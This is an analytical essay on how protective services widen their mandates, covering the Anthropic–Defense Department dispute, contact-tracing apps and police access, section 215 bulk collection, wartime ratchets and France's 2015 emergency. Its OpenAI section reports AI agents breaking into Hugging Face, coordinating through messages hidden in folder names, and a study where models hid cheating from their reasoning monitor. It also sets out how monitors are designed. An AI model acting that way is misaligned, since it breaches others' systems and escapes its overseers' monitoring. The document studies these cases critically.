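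Some extensions failed. In 2018 the European Commission proposed a law under which authorities could have required platforms to use automated tools against terrorist content. The regulation the EU adopted in 2021 rules out any such requirement. Also in 2021, Apple announced that it would check photos on people's phones against digital fingerprints of child abuse images before the photos reached its cloud storage, and promised to refuse government demands to look for other material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, cited the database of terrorist content as evidence that such systems expand beyond their first task. Apple's promise evidently did little to reassure people who had watched that database grow, and the company dropped the plan in December 2022.

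### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The US Defense Department and Anthropic argued publicly about the tasks the department could give Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model. The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, runs the model, so it is the operator in this case and Anthropic is only the supplier. According to the undisputed facts in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't see the department's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model it has delivered. Its limits on the department's use of Claude were purely contractual.

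Anthropic had already loosened those limits a good deal. From March 2025, national security users had their own version of Claude, called Claude Gov. By January 2026, its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, with fewer restrictions than commercial customers face. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that the commercial model refused some of its prompts, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work.

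In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on its internal platform, GenAI.mil, the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction on Claude's use. It wanted a clause that let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

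Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, it argued instead that AI makes possible what existing law "was not written to address". For example, an official may lawfully read one public record about a person, and this draws little objection because reading a million of them would take a huge staff. A model can read them without that staff, so "lawful" then covers something that legislators never had to consider.

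Judge Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, summarises the department's position that it, and not a private company, must decide which functions are safe for its AI tools. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports a Pentagon spokesman's statement that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, later said that Anthropic had wanted the department to call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of its exclusions. A commander could reasonably find such a requirement intolerable. Elected officials also answer to voters and courts for what the armed forces do, in a way that a supplier's executives do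 not.

If the department wanted neither use, accepting the two exclusions would barely have restricted it when it signed. It objected to another party deciding which uses were excluded. Anthropic had little reason to insist on the exclusions if it trusted that the law would keep forbidding those uses. The dispute was therefore less about the two uses than about who could refuse tasks that nobody had thought of yet.

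### Two designations, two courts

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept his terms. If it refused, the department would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. In early March he made the designation formal under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each in a different court.

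In California, Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction on 26 March. She wrote that the department had "no legitimate basis" to infer from Anthropic's open insistence on its restrictions that it might become a saboteur (SiliconANGLE, *Judge issues block on Pentagon's label of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 27 August she gave final judgment for Anthropic and set aside the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a prior hearing. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic kept a back door into deployed models. Lin also pointed out that the threat to compel supply treated the company as essential, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. The department remained free to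 choose another supplier.

The government won in Washington, where the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial loss against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The statute in the California case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system, but the one in Washington, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, whatever the motive, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds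 the Anthropic Ban* explained. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the surrounding words showed that Congress meant deceptive or hostile manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction the government dislikes.

The two courts weighed the same incidents differently. Judge Lin treated the refusals at the public health agency as a problem with the commercial model that Anthropic had helped to fix, while the appeals court took them as evidence that Claude might refuse a government task. The courts also differed over a query about the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin found that an unnamed Anthropic executive had commented to a software vendor, that nobody had tried to stop the use, and that Anthropic's chief executive had confirmed that he had no objection. Steptoe's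 *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court read the query as a claim that a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use, and accepted the department's concern that lives could be at risk if a model refused mid-operation. Judge Katsas wrote that a critical defence system might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

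That fear has some basis, since models do refuse things unpredictably. But the refusals at the health agency came from a commercial model with commercial safeguards. Claude Gov's monitoring can't intervene, and the department tests each new model before approving it. The evidence that two contractual exclusions would make Claude Gov fail in combat seems weak, and the majority upheld the designation largely because the law requires only that the Secretary's judgement be reasonable. Neither court had to decide whether the exclusions were wise.

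Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. A week later, seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the reasons for the designation came only after it was made (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government's appeal against the March injunction was still open in October (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*).

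The department began replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. OpenAI announced an agreement with it late on 27 February, the day of the deadline (Liang 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). By June, Michael said, the department had moved about two-thirds of its Anthropic-based infrastructure to competitors, and it was putting OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini on classified networks, MeriTalk reported. A supplier's refusal achieves less when the buyer can switch to another supplier.

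### How much of this applies to a narrow service

The dispute is weak evidence about emergencies. The department made its demand in autumn 2025, months before the war with Iran, when it had no declared emergency or attack to cite. The emergency later became a reason for courts to defer. The D.C. Circuit excused the lack of a prior hearing partly because the war began within days of the dispute coming to a head, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

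This isn't mandate creep either, because the department asked for the whole change at once and both sides understood what it was. But the clause it asked for would make later creep hard to see. Each addition to a list of permitted tasks leaves a record, whereas "all lawful uses" lets the operator move from translating documents to profiling people without changing any term. The clause resembles the hypothetical law that gave the hospital operator "such further data as the operator considers necessary".

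A hospital operator also lacks most of the department's power. It can't bar a supplier from other customers' business or threaten to compel supply, but it can change suppliers, and that may give it enough leverage. Suppose the supplier of its general model forbids the monitoring of employees. That clause protects the nurses only if the supplier learns of a breach and is willing to lose the contract over it. In the Claude case, the supplier cared a great deal about its restrictions but still couldn't directly see what its customer was doing.

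The Washington ruling may matter more to narrow services than the dispute that led to it. If training a general model to refuse a task counts as manipulation, a supplier that builds in refusals takes on a legal risk when it sells to the US government. A supplier whose detector was simply never trained to monitor staff hasn't built in a refusal. By that reasoning, which no court has yet applied to such a product, a supplier that wants to limit how its product is used would take less legal risk by selling a special-purpose tool. But the ruling is broad. National Law Review suggests that it could apply to a software company merely because the company can cut off customers who don't pay, so a supplier that can switch off its narrow product might also be at risk.

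### Stronger tools for selected defenders

In programmes for cyber defenders, the supplier sets the first limits and then loosens them itself. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos model for defensive security work. Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic didn't offer the first version to the public. The first participants included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports widely used free software. Anthropic expected them to search their own code for flaws, secure the machines on their networks and carry out penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission to learn how an intruder could get in.

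The group with access to Mythos grew within weeks. Judge Lin recorded that Anthropic briefed senior officials in several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later extended access to government partners. She also cited news reports from around mid-April that the White House budget office was setting up rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it. This was about six weeks after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The former officials who backed Anthropic's rehearing petition cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as a sign of the harm exclusion could do.

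Admitting a new user can widen the tasks even if the wording of the terms stays the same. Penetration testers and intruders use much the same skills, but a penetration tester's work is defensive because the target's owner has agreed to it. That consent is fairly easy to establish when a browser maker looks for flaws in its own browser. The National Security Agency protects government systems and also spies on foreign ones, so a flaw it finds in common software is useful for both purposes. The reports that Judge Lin cited are evidence that the agency had the model, but they don't show which purpose it was used for.

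OpenAI runs a comparable programme, Daybreak. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations in September 2026, the publicly released version refused advanced cyber requests. OpenAI said in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that it planned to use Daybreak to expand access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards.

There is a good case for widening both programmes. Attackers will eventually get comparable tools, and small hospitals' software has flaws too, so reserving the strongest models for the largest companies leaves the weakest defenders without them. But the supplier has to take each new participant's purposes partly on trust. If the operator of the hospital service joined, its model could break into the hospitals' own machines to test them. The operator could assign that job by adding a sentence to the model's instructions, while its agreement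 with the hospitals still mentioned only ransomware.

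## How data access widens

The operator of the hospital service can widen its data access in three ways. It can collect new data, such as login records. It can use existing records for a new purpose, as when a manager asks which staff were on the network the night some morphine went missing. Or it can interpret the written rule more broadly without changing it, for instance by deciding that "network metadata" includes email subject lines.

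New collection is the easiest to notice, because engineers have to connect a source and somebody usually signs for the work. Reusing existing data may take a single query. A broader reading of an existing permission may take only a lawyer's memo, and an auditor who compared the settings before and after could find no difference.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments built services for the narrow task of finding people who had been near somebody infected. The designs differed greatly, and police in several countries then wanted the data.

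### TraceTogether and the police

Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. *BlueTrace* (Bay, Kek and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. A user registers a phone number, and the health authority's server assigns a random user ID. The server then sends the phone a batch of temporary IDs. Each contains the user ID and a validity period, encrypted with a key that only the health authority holds. Nearby phones swap temporary IDs over Bluetooth. Each ID expires after about 15 minutes, so a stranger with a receiver can't follow a phone around town. The log of encounters stays on the phone until its owner tests positive and agrees to upload it. The authority then decrypts the log, looks up the phone numbers and calls the close contacts.

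Phone owners can't read the logs on their phones, but the government can turn those logs into lists of people. Although the design protected users from each other very well, their privacy from the government lasted only while the government used the logs for their intended purpose.

In June 2020, Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, assured the public that TraceTogether data would be used only for contact tracing. On 4 January 2021, a junior minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations (Tan, 2021, *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*). Balakrishnan explained the next day that section 20 of the Criminal Procedure Code lets the police order anyone to hand over data, a phone or a TraceTogether token (Balakrishnan, 2021, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*). "Frankly, I had not thought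 of the CPC when I spoke earlier", he said. The South China Morning Post reported that the police had so far used the data in one murder investigation.

The police power was older than the app, so nobody had widened a permission. Users had relied on a promise that allowed fewer uses of their data than the law did. In February the government introduced a bill under an urgent procedure that allows all three readings in one sitting. According to *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, the bill limited public agencies to using the data for contact tracing, except in seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, killings, kidnapping and rape. The limit overrides any other written law, and an official who breaks it risks a fine of up to S$20,000, two years in prison, or both.

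The act gave police much less access than the law allowed in January, but more than the promise of June 2020 did. Whether Singapore is an example of mandate creep or of its repair depends on whether the original mandate was the law or the promise. A user who installed the app in the summer of 2020 would surely say it was the promise.

Breaking a promise like this can make the system less useful to its operator, because an encounter only enters the log if both people carry the app. Coverage therefore grows with the square of adoption, as Bay and colleagues point out. If people mix at random, 50% adoption covers 25% of encounters, and the 78% that Singapore had reached by January 2021 covers about 61%. A modest exodus would have noticeably reduced coverage, but it didn't happen. By 30 April about 92% of residents over the age of six had joined, which covers 85% of encounters, and only 1,155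 people had asked to leave, as Balakrishnan (2021) told parliament in *TraceTogether Programme Data Deregistration*.

These figures are weak evidence that people didn't mind. The opposition leader, Singh (2021), recalled in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* that in November 2020 the government had linked the next stage of reopening to 70% sign-up. People who had lost faith could also stop carrying the token without asking anyone's permission.

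TraceTogether also came to collect some new data. In the April 2020 design, a phone number was the only personal detail on the server. A year later, the registration data included national identity numbers.

By 1 February 2024, Singapore had deleted the contact-tracing data and dismantled the servers, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued that outsiders would need an audit to confirm the deletion. The only personal data left is what the police used in the murder case, which they are keeping indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction.

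### A ban that failed and a ban that held

In Germany, the law already forbade what the police did. The official app used a system from Apple and Google that gave the authorities no list of contacts. At first it also couldn't register restaurant visits or detect clusters, so private developers built the Luca app to fill the gap, according to Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe. Luca recorded each guest's full name, address, phone number and length of stay.

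In November 2021 a man fell to his death after leaving a restaurant in Mainz. To find witnesses, the police asked the municipal health authority for the restaurant's data from Luca, a Covid tracing app, and got the details of 21 people, according to The Local's *German police under fire for using Covid tracing app to find witnesses* (2022). Only health authorities had a right to the data. An account in 9to5Mac suggests that the authorities simulated an infection at the restaurant to release it. The Mainz prosecutors later admitted that the request had "no legal basis" and promised to stop using the data (The National's *Germany's Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022)).

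The ban in Mainz depended on a health official refusing a police request, but the official complied. The ban did work afterwards, in that the prosecutors could not defend the practice and had to apologise.

Australia built its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, on code Singapore had released. The health minister banned other uses of the app's data by order the day before the launch in April 2020, and parliament turned the order into a statute in May. Anyone who collected, used or disclosed the data for a purpose not on the short permitted list risked five years in prison. The ban overrode other laws, so the police couldn't obtain the data with an ordinary warrant. The statute also made it a crime to force anyone to install the app.

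No police force is known to have used COVIDSafe data. In November 2020 the watchdog for Australia's intelligence agencies reported that some of them had picked up COVIDSafe data by accident while collecting other material, but it found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. This was a weak test of whether access would widen, because few infected people uploaded data from the app and police therefore had little to ask for. The government retired the app in August 2022, when the health minister said it had found only two infections that human tracers had missed.

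Police in Western Australia used records from SafeWA, the state's check-in app for shops and restaurants, in a murder investigation. The federal law banning such use covered only COVIDSafe, the national contact-tracing app, so the state parliament had to pass its own ban in June 2021.

### Contact records that stay on the phone

The Apple and Google system starts from the same Bluetooth exchange but gives no authority a key. Once a day each phone generates a random number, which the companies call a temporary exposure key. *Apple and Google's Exposure Notification Cryptography Specification* sets out how the phone derives from it the identifiers that it broadcasts:

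identifier key = a one-way function of the daily key

identifier = the current ten-minute interval, encrypted with the identifier key

The phone switches to a new identifier about every 15 minutes. Nobody can tell that two identifiers came from the same phone unless they have the daily key, which lets anyone regenerate all 144 identifiers that the phone could have used that day.

Each phone keeps a list of the identifiers it has received. When a user tests positive and consents, the phone uploads its own daily keys for the last 14 days, but the list of received identifiers stays on the phone. Every other phone downloads the keys, regenerates the identifiers (14 × 144, or 2,016 for each infected user) and checks for them in its own list. If it finds a match that lasted long enough, it warns its owner. At most, the app tells the health authority that a contact occurred, on which day, for how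 long and at what signal strength, but not who was involved, as PC World explained. Phones delete keys and identifiers after 14 days.

If the Mainz police had asked the health authority for data from the official app, the authority could not have given them a list of witnesses. The server held random numbers from people who had tested positive and agreed to share them, but no names, restaurants or record of who had met whom. The Herald Project, which develops contact-tracing software, says "decentralised" means in practice that the health authority can't hold a full contact graph that another part of the state might abuse.

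Singapore's government held a key that could link TraceTogether identifiers to people, and the police used the app's data. Germany's government couldn't link identifiers from its official app to people. This explains the difference better than 9to5Mac's account, which was that the German app doesn't track location, because TraceTogether didn't track location either.

Even with this protection, an investigator who seized two phones and broke into both could check whether they had been close together in the past fortnight, but could not use one phone to find the names of strangers. The companies also promise in *Apple and Google's COVID-19 Exposure Notification Using Bluetooth Low Energy* that only public health authorities will use the system, and only for the pandemic. The two companies control nearly all the world's phones and could change this policy with a software update.

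The policy blocked at least one expansion of data access. In April 2021 Apple and Google refused to publish an update to the app for England and Wales that would have asked infected users to upload a list of the venues they had checked into, because their terms barred apps on the system from collecting location data. The two companies could enforce their terms more easily than Anthropic could enforce its own against the Defense Department, because they inspect every app before it reaches their stores.

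Singapore turned the system down because it only showed users a warning, and human tracers needed to know how, when, where and from whom an infection had spread, the same minister told CNN in *Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Skype Interview (2020)*. Bay and colleagues add that a tracer can correct a machine's mistakes, for example by treating a short meeting in an unventilated room as a close contact. Losing the tracers' information and judgment can create pressure for wider data access. In Germany, the official app gave tracers too little information, so venues and health offices adopted a second app, Luca, that gave them names.

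### What differed besides the design

| Service | What the operator could hand over | Rule on other uses | Known police use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether, Singapore | Logs it could decrypt and link to people | A promise, then from February 2021 a statute with seven exceptions | One murder case by January 2021 |
| Luca, Germany | Names, addresses, phone numbers, length of stay | Health authorities only | 21 people's details in Mainz |
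| COVIDSafe, Australia | Logs it could decrypt and link to people | Statutory ban from the first weeks | None known |
| Apps on the Apple and Google system | Random keys from infected users who agreed | The companies' terms and national law | None known |

The four rows support few conclusions because the countries differ in many other ways. Singapore's police, for example, have unusually broad powers to demand data. The services also collected different data, and a guest list with names is more useful for finding witnesses than a Bluetooth log. The last column includes only what someone found out, which in Singapore took a question in parliament.

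Two pairs are more informative than the whole table. TraceTogether and COVIDSafe used much the same technology under different laws, and only the Singaporean police got data. COVIDSafe's few uploads may explain that difference just as well as the statute does. The two German apps operated at the same time under the same police and privacy law, and the police got data from the one whose operator had a list. I would put more weight on the German pair because the official app's design kept data from the police without anyone having to refuse a request. However, it is only one pair, and the official app had no record of restaurant guests that the police might have wanted.

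For the hospital service, the equivalent design would match traffic against known ransomware on each hospital's own machines and send out only the match. The operator would have no store of metadata from forty hospitals for a manager or a detective to request. The operator also couldn't spot a gang moving from one hospital to the next, a limitation much like the one Singapore's tracers complained about.

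### How "relevant" came to cover every phone call

In the third route, a rule's wording stays the same but is interpreted more broadly. Neither design nor deletion does much to prevent this. The best-documented case is section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed in October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. It let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, to order a company to hand over "any tangible things" for an investigation into terrorism or espionage. When Congress renewed the section in March 2006, it added an apparent restriction, requiring the FBI to show reasonable grounds to believe that the things it wanted were relevant to an authorised investigation.

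In May 2006 the court accepted that the records of nearly every phone call in the United States met that test. The argument was roughly that nobody knows in advance who a terrorist's associates are, but the National Security Agency could find them by starting from a suspect's number and following the calls outwards. It could only do this if the records were already in one place, because phone companies delete them at different times. On this reasoning, the whole collection was relevant because it contained relevant records that the agency could not find otherwise.

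The agency had been collecting these records since autumn 2001 on the president's authority alone, so the new reading supplied a legal basis for existing collection.

The court limited how the records could be searched but not how they were collected. An analyst needed a reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to a terrorist group before searching from it, and could then follow calls for up to three steps. If each phone is in touch with 100 others, three steps from a single number reach about 1.01 million numbers (100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000), less any overlap. For a while, the agency also failed to follow these limits. In early 2009 it admitted to the court that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on a daily alert list had met the standard.

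Congress renewed the section in 2010 and again in 2011. Members could read classified briefings on the programme, but voters had only the statute, which didn't mention it. In June 2013 The Guardian published a court order to the phone company Verizon, which the former contractor Edward Snowden had leaked. The following January the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded that section 215 didn't authorise the programme. The board had found no case in which the records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The government treated records as relevant if they might prove useful one day, a standard that excludes nothing. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York called this concept of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

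Congress replaced the arrangement in June 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. The phone companies now kept the data, and the government had to name a specific term, such as a phone number, to request records. The agency received only records within two steps of an approved number. If each phone has 100 contacts, two steps cover about 10,100 numbers, instead of the 1.01 million within three steps. The agency still received more than 500 million call records in 2017 for about 40 targets, partly because the count includes duplicates. In 2018 it announced that it was deleting everything it had collected under the new law because some companies had sent records it had no right to receive. It later stopped using the power. Section 215 lapsed on 15 March 2020 after the House and Senate failed to agree on a renewal, although investigators could still use it in cases that had begun earlier.

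Bulk collection under the 2006 reading lasted about nine and a half years. For the first seven, until Edward Snowden's leak, people outside the government couldn't object because they didn't know about it. A court had approved the reading, but it heard only the government's side, and its decision stayed secret. Most operators wouldn't seek even that much review. The hospital operator could reinterpret "network metadata" just as broadly in an afternoon, and no one would leak the change to the nurses.

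### OpenAI's wider monitoring

A more respectable version of the argument for relevance appears in security work, where almost any record might help a monitor tell an attack from ordinary activity. OpenAI openly argued for more data after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, the company announced that it would extend chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reads the reasoning that another writes out before it acts. OpenAI already monitored many of its large training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not the tests in which the break-in began.

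OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the requirement covers any use with tools. OpenAI aims to cover "all workloads where the model is connected to tools", according to its technical report on the incident. The monitors read the model's available reasoning, its actions with tools, and sequences of activity. They look for behavior such as cheating, data theft and attempts to get around safeguards.

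The break-in shows why context helps. The agents left each other messages in the names of folders on a server meant only to supply software packages. A monitor that sees only one agent create one folder has nothing to flag. If it can see many agents' actions together, it may detect that the folder names form a conversation. If it can also read the agents' reasoning, it may find reasoning about whether breaking into an outside company is allowed. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already argued that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

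Giving a monitor more context can also reduce false alarms. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, 20 of them harmful. A monitor that reads only the actions catches 15 of these and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless actions, so staff face about 1,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than 2% of alerts are real. Now suppose the monitor also reads the agents' reasoning, and as a result catches 18 and wrongly flags only one in 20,000. Roughly a quarter of alerts are then real, and staff face about 50 false alarms a day, so they read far fewer innocent sessions even though the monitor reads much more data.

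OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This comparison slightly favours the monitor, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring of this kind of behaviour. Missing data was also only part of the problem. An internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the board, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Better monitoring wouldn't have helped much if people had treated its alerts the same way. OpenAI now also expects responders to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

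### What an open extension needs

OpenAI's extension isn't mandate creep as defined here, because the company decided on the whole change and published it. It named the end point, all workloads with tools, instead of adding one kind of workload every few weeks. It also gave a reason that outsiders can argue with.

The reason for adding a data source has to be more specific than "more context would help", because that is true of nearly every source and doesn't tell an operator where to stop. The operator should be able to show what each new source catches that the existing ones miss. OpenAI's figure of a day is for the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning and how much from the tool logs. For the hospitals, the operator could replay the payroll clerk's break-in without login records, with all of them, and with only those for accounts that can open patient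 files. If the system catches the thief just as early with the narrower set, access to the wider one isn't justified.

In a training run, the monitor reads mostly machine output. But when an agent handles an employee's email, its monitor also reads the employee's correspondence, because the agent will quote the email in its reasoning. As coverage spreads from tests to everyday use, a measure aimed at AI systems becomes partly aimed at people, without any change in its wording. An operator making an honest proposal would tell those people in advance and let somebody outside its own management object on their behalf. OpenAI's safety advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board review the response to the incident, which is more than many operators have, but neither represents the people whose messages the monitor reads.

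Finally, an open extension needs a rule against reusing the records. OpenAI's plan lists what the monitors look for and who gets the alerts, but it sets no time limit on keeping the records and doesn't exclude other uses of them. One such use, training the model on the records, would damage the monitor itself. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to keep the cheating out of its written reasoning and often went on cheating. A company that wants its monitor to keep working therefore has its own reason to avoid such training. Neither the company nor the hospital operator has a comparable reason to keep the records from the personnel department, so the nurses would need that limit in writing before the monitor starts receiving their login records.

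## How temporary services become permanent

The operator of the hospital service promised to switch it off after 90 days and delete its records. The operator can break that promise just by renewing the service once more, but keeping it requires somebody to act when the attacks have faded and most people are thinking about something else. Governments face a similar choice after wars and economic slumps, and they often keep part of what they took on. Economists and historians disagree about whether this happens regularly enough to count as a rule.

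### Higgs's five phases

Robert Higgs, an American economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows during crises and doesn't fully shrink afterwards. *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (Higgs, 2009) restates the argument as five phases. In normal times government grows slowly, because almost every large proposal has organised opponents who can block or weaken it. When a crisis breaks out, frightened people demand that the government act, the opponents give way, and government expands quickly. In the phase Higgs calls maturity, officials make the new programmes work and defend their budgets, while the public gets used to them. Retrenchment follows once the danger has passed, but government stays larger than it was before the crisis. It then resumes its slow growth from that higher level.

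Higgs compares the size of government after a crisis with the size it would have reached without one. Suppose an agency's budget of $100m normally grows by 4% a year. A crisis doubles it, and five years later it has fallen back to $130m. Normal growth would have brought it to about $122m, so the ratchet accounts for only about $8m of the $30m increase. Higgs wants to measure more than budgets, but his "true size of government" combines size, scope and power, and there is no unit for that combination.

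In his account, people he calls opportunists drive the process. Inside government, officials keep plans ready until a crisis makes it possible to adopt them. He describes the Patriot Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions that the Justice Department had long wanted. Outside government, lobbies do the same, as American farm groups did with the subsidy schemes that became law in 1933. A hospital operator whose engineers had wanted login records for years would fit the pattern if it justified obtaining them as a response to the payroll clerk's stolen password.

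During retrenchment, the opportunists have to defend their gains. By then each programme has a bureau that runs it, legislators who oversee its money and private firms that profit from it. All of them would lose something valuable if it closed, while the savings would be spread thinly over everybody else. Higgs adds that "people will fight harder to keep an established benefit" than to win it in the first place.

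One tactic for keeping an emergency organisation going is to redefine the threat. American military spending rose from about 1% of national income in 1940 to more than 40% at the wartime peak. After Germany and Japan surrendered, military leaders argued for a large force to face the Soviet Union. Another tactic is to give the organisation a new job. The War Finance Corporation, which had steered capital to war industries in the First World War, turned to financing exports. A wartime agency that built merchant ships became a government shipping line.

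These beneficiaries supply the mechanism that Posner and Vermeule said the ratchet theory lacked. If Higgs is right about them, a power is harder to withdraw when it has a staff, a budget and suppliers than when it exists only on paper.

### How well the ratchet stands up

Warren Samuels, an economist who studied how law and markets shape each other, objected that a prior ideology drives Higgs's explanation. He also argued that Higgs misjudged the extent of economic command and control and failed to deal with alternative explanations. The idea of a "true size" of government illustrates the difficulty. A government that enforces property rights through its courts is deciding who may command whom, so someone who counts price controls as government but not property law has partly decided how large government is before looking at any data.

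Higgs's theory has a related weakness. He says that the ratchet works only where the public already looks to government first for rescue in an emergency. If powers shrank fully after a crisis, he could reply that the public there lacked this belief. Unless somebody had measured the belief beforehand, almost any result would fit the theory. His point about beneficiaries depends much less on ideology, because supporters and opponents of large government can both check whether a programme's contractors lobbied to keep it.

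Economists have mostly tested a narrower claim about spending. Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman studied British figures from 1890 to 1955 in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They argued that people's idea of a tolerable tax burden limits spending in peacetime. A war forces taxes up, people get used to paying them, and afterwards the government can spend part of the money on other things. They called this the displacement effect. British government spending was roughly an eighth of national income before the First World War, about half at the height of the war and about a quarter in the 1920s. It settled at over a third after the Second World War.

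Later researchers tried to separate displacement from growth that would have happened anyway. Gupta (1967) compared government spending per head with income per head in five countries and found that, in most of them, spending had shifted upwards relative to income after the world wars and the Depression. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), used longer series for Britain, France, the United States and Japan and found lasting increases after global wars but generally not after smaller ones. On that evidence, an ordinary emergency may have no lasting effect on the budget.

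The result also depends on the starting year. American federal spending rose from about 10% of national income in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell to about 11% in 1948, almost back to its 1940 level. But the 1940 figure already included Depression programmes. Compared with 1929, when the figure was about 3%, the rise was large and lasting.

Budgets are a poor guide to whether a protective service has become permanent, because a permission to read login records could last for decades without appearing in anyone's spending.

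### France after November 2015

On 13 November 2015 attackers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and President François Hollande declared a state of emergency under a law dating from 1955. Police could search homes without a judge's approval, and the interior minister could confine people to their homes. The emergency could last only 12 days without parliament's approval, and parliament extended it six times.

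Within weeks the minister had also used the power to put 24 climate activists under house arrest during the United Nations climate conference in Paris, although he didn't suspect them of terrorism. France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted this in December 2015, reasoning that police busy with the terrorist threat could not also deal with violent protests.

On 14 July 2016 Hollande announced that the emergency would lapse later that month. That evening a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Parliament then renewed the emergency for six months.

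It finally ended on 1 November 2017, two days after a new law had moved weaker versions of four of its powers into ordinary law:

- House arrest became an order to stay within a given area, no smaller than a municipality, and to report to the police at most once a day.
- Searches of homes now needed a judge's approval.
- Prefects, who represent the state in each region, could still close places of worship, but only to prevent terrorism.
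- Prefects could set up security zones around places or events at risk of terrorism and control who entered, under a provision that the Conseil constitutionnel (2018), the court that reviews French laws, later examined.

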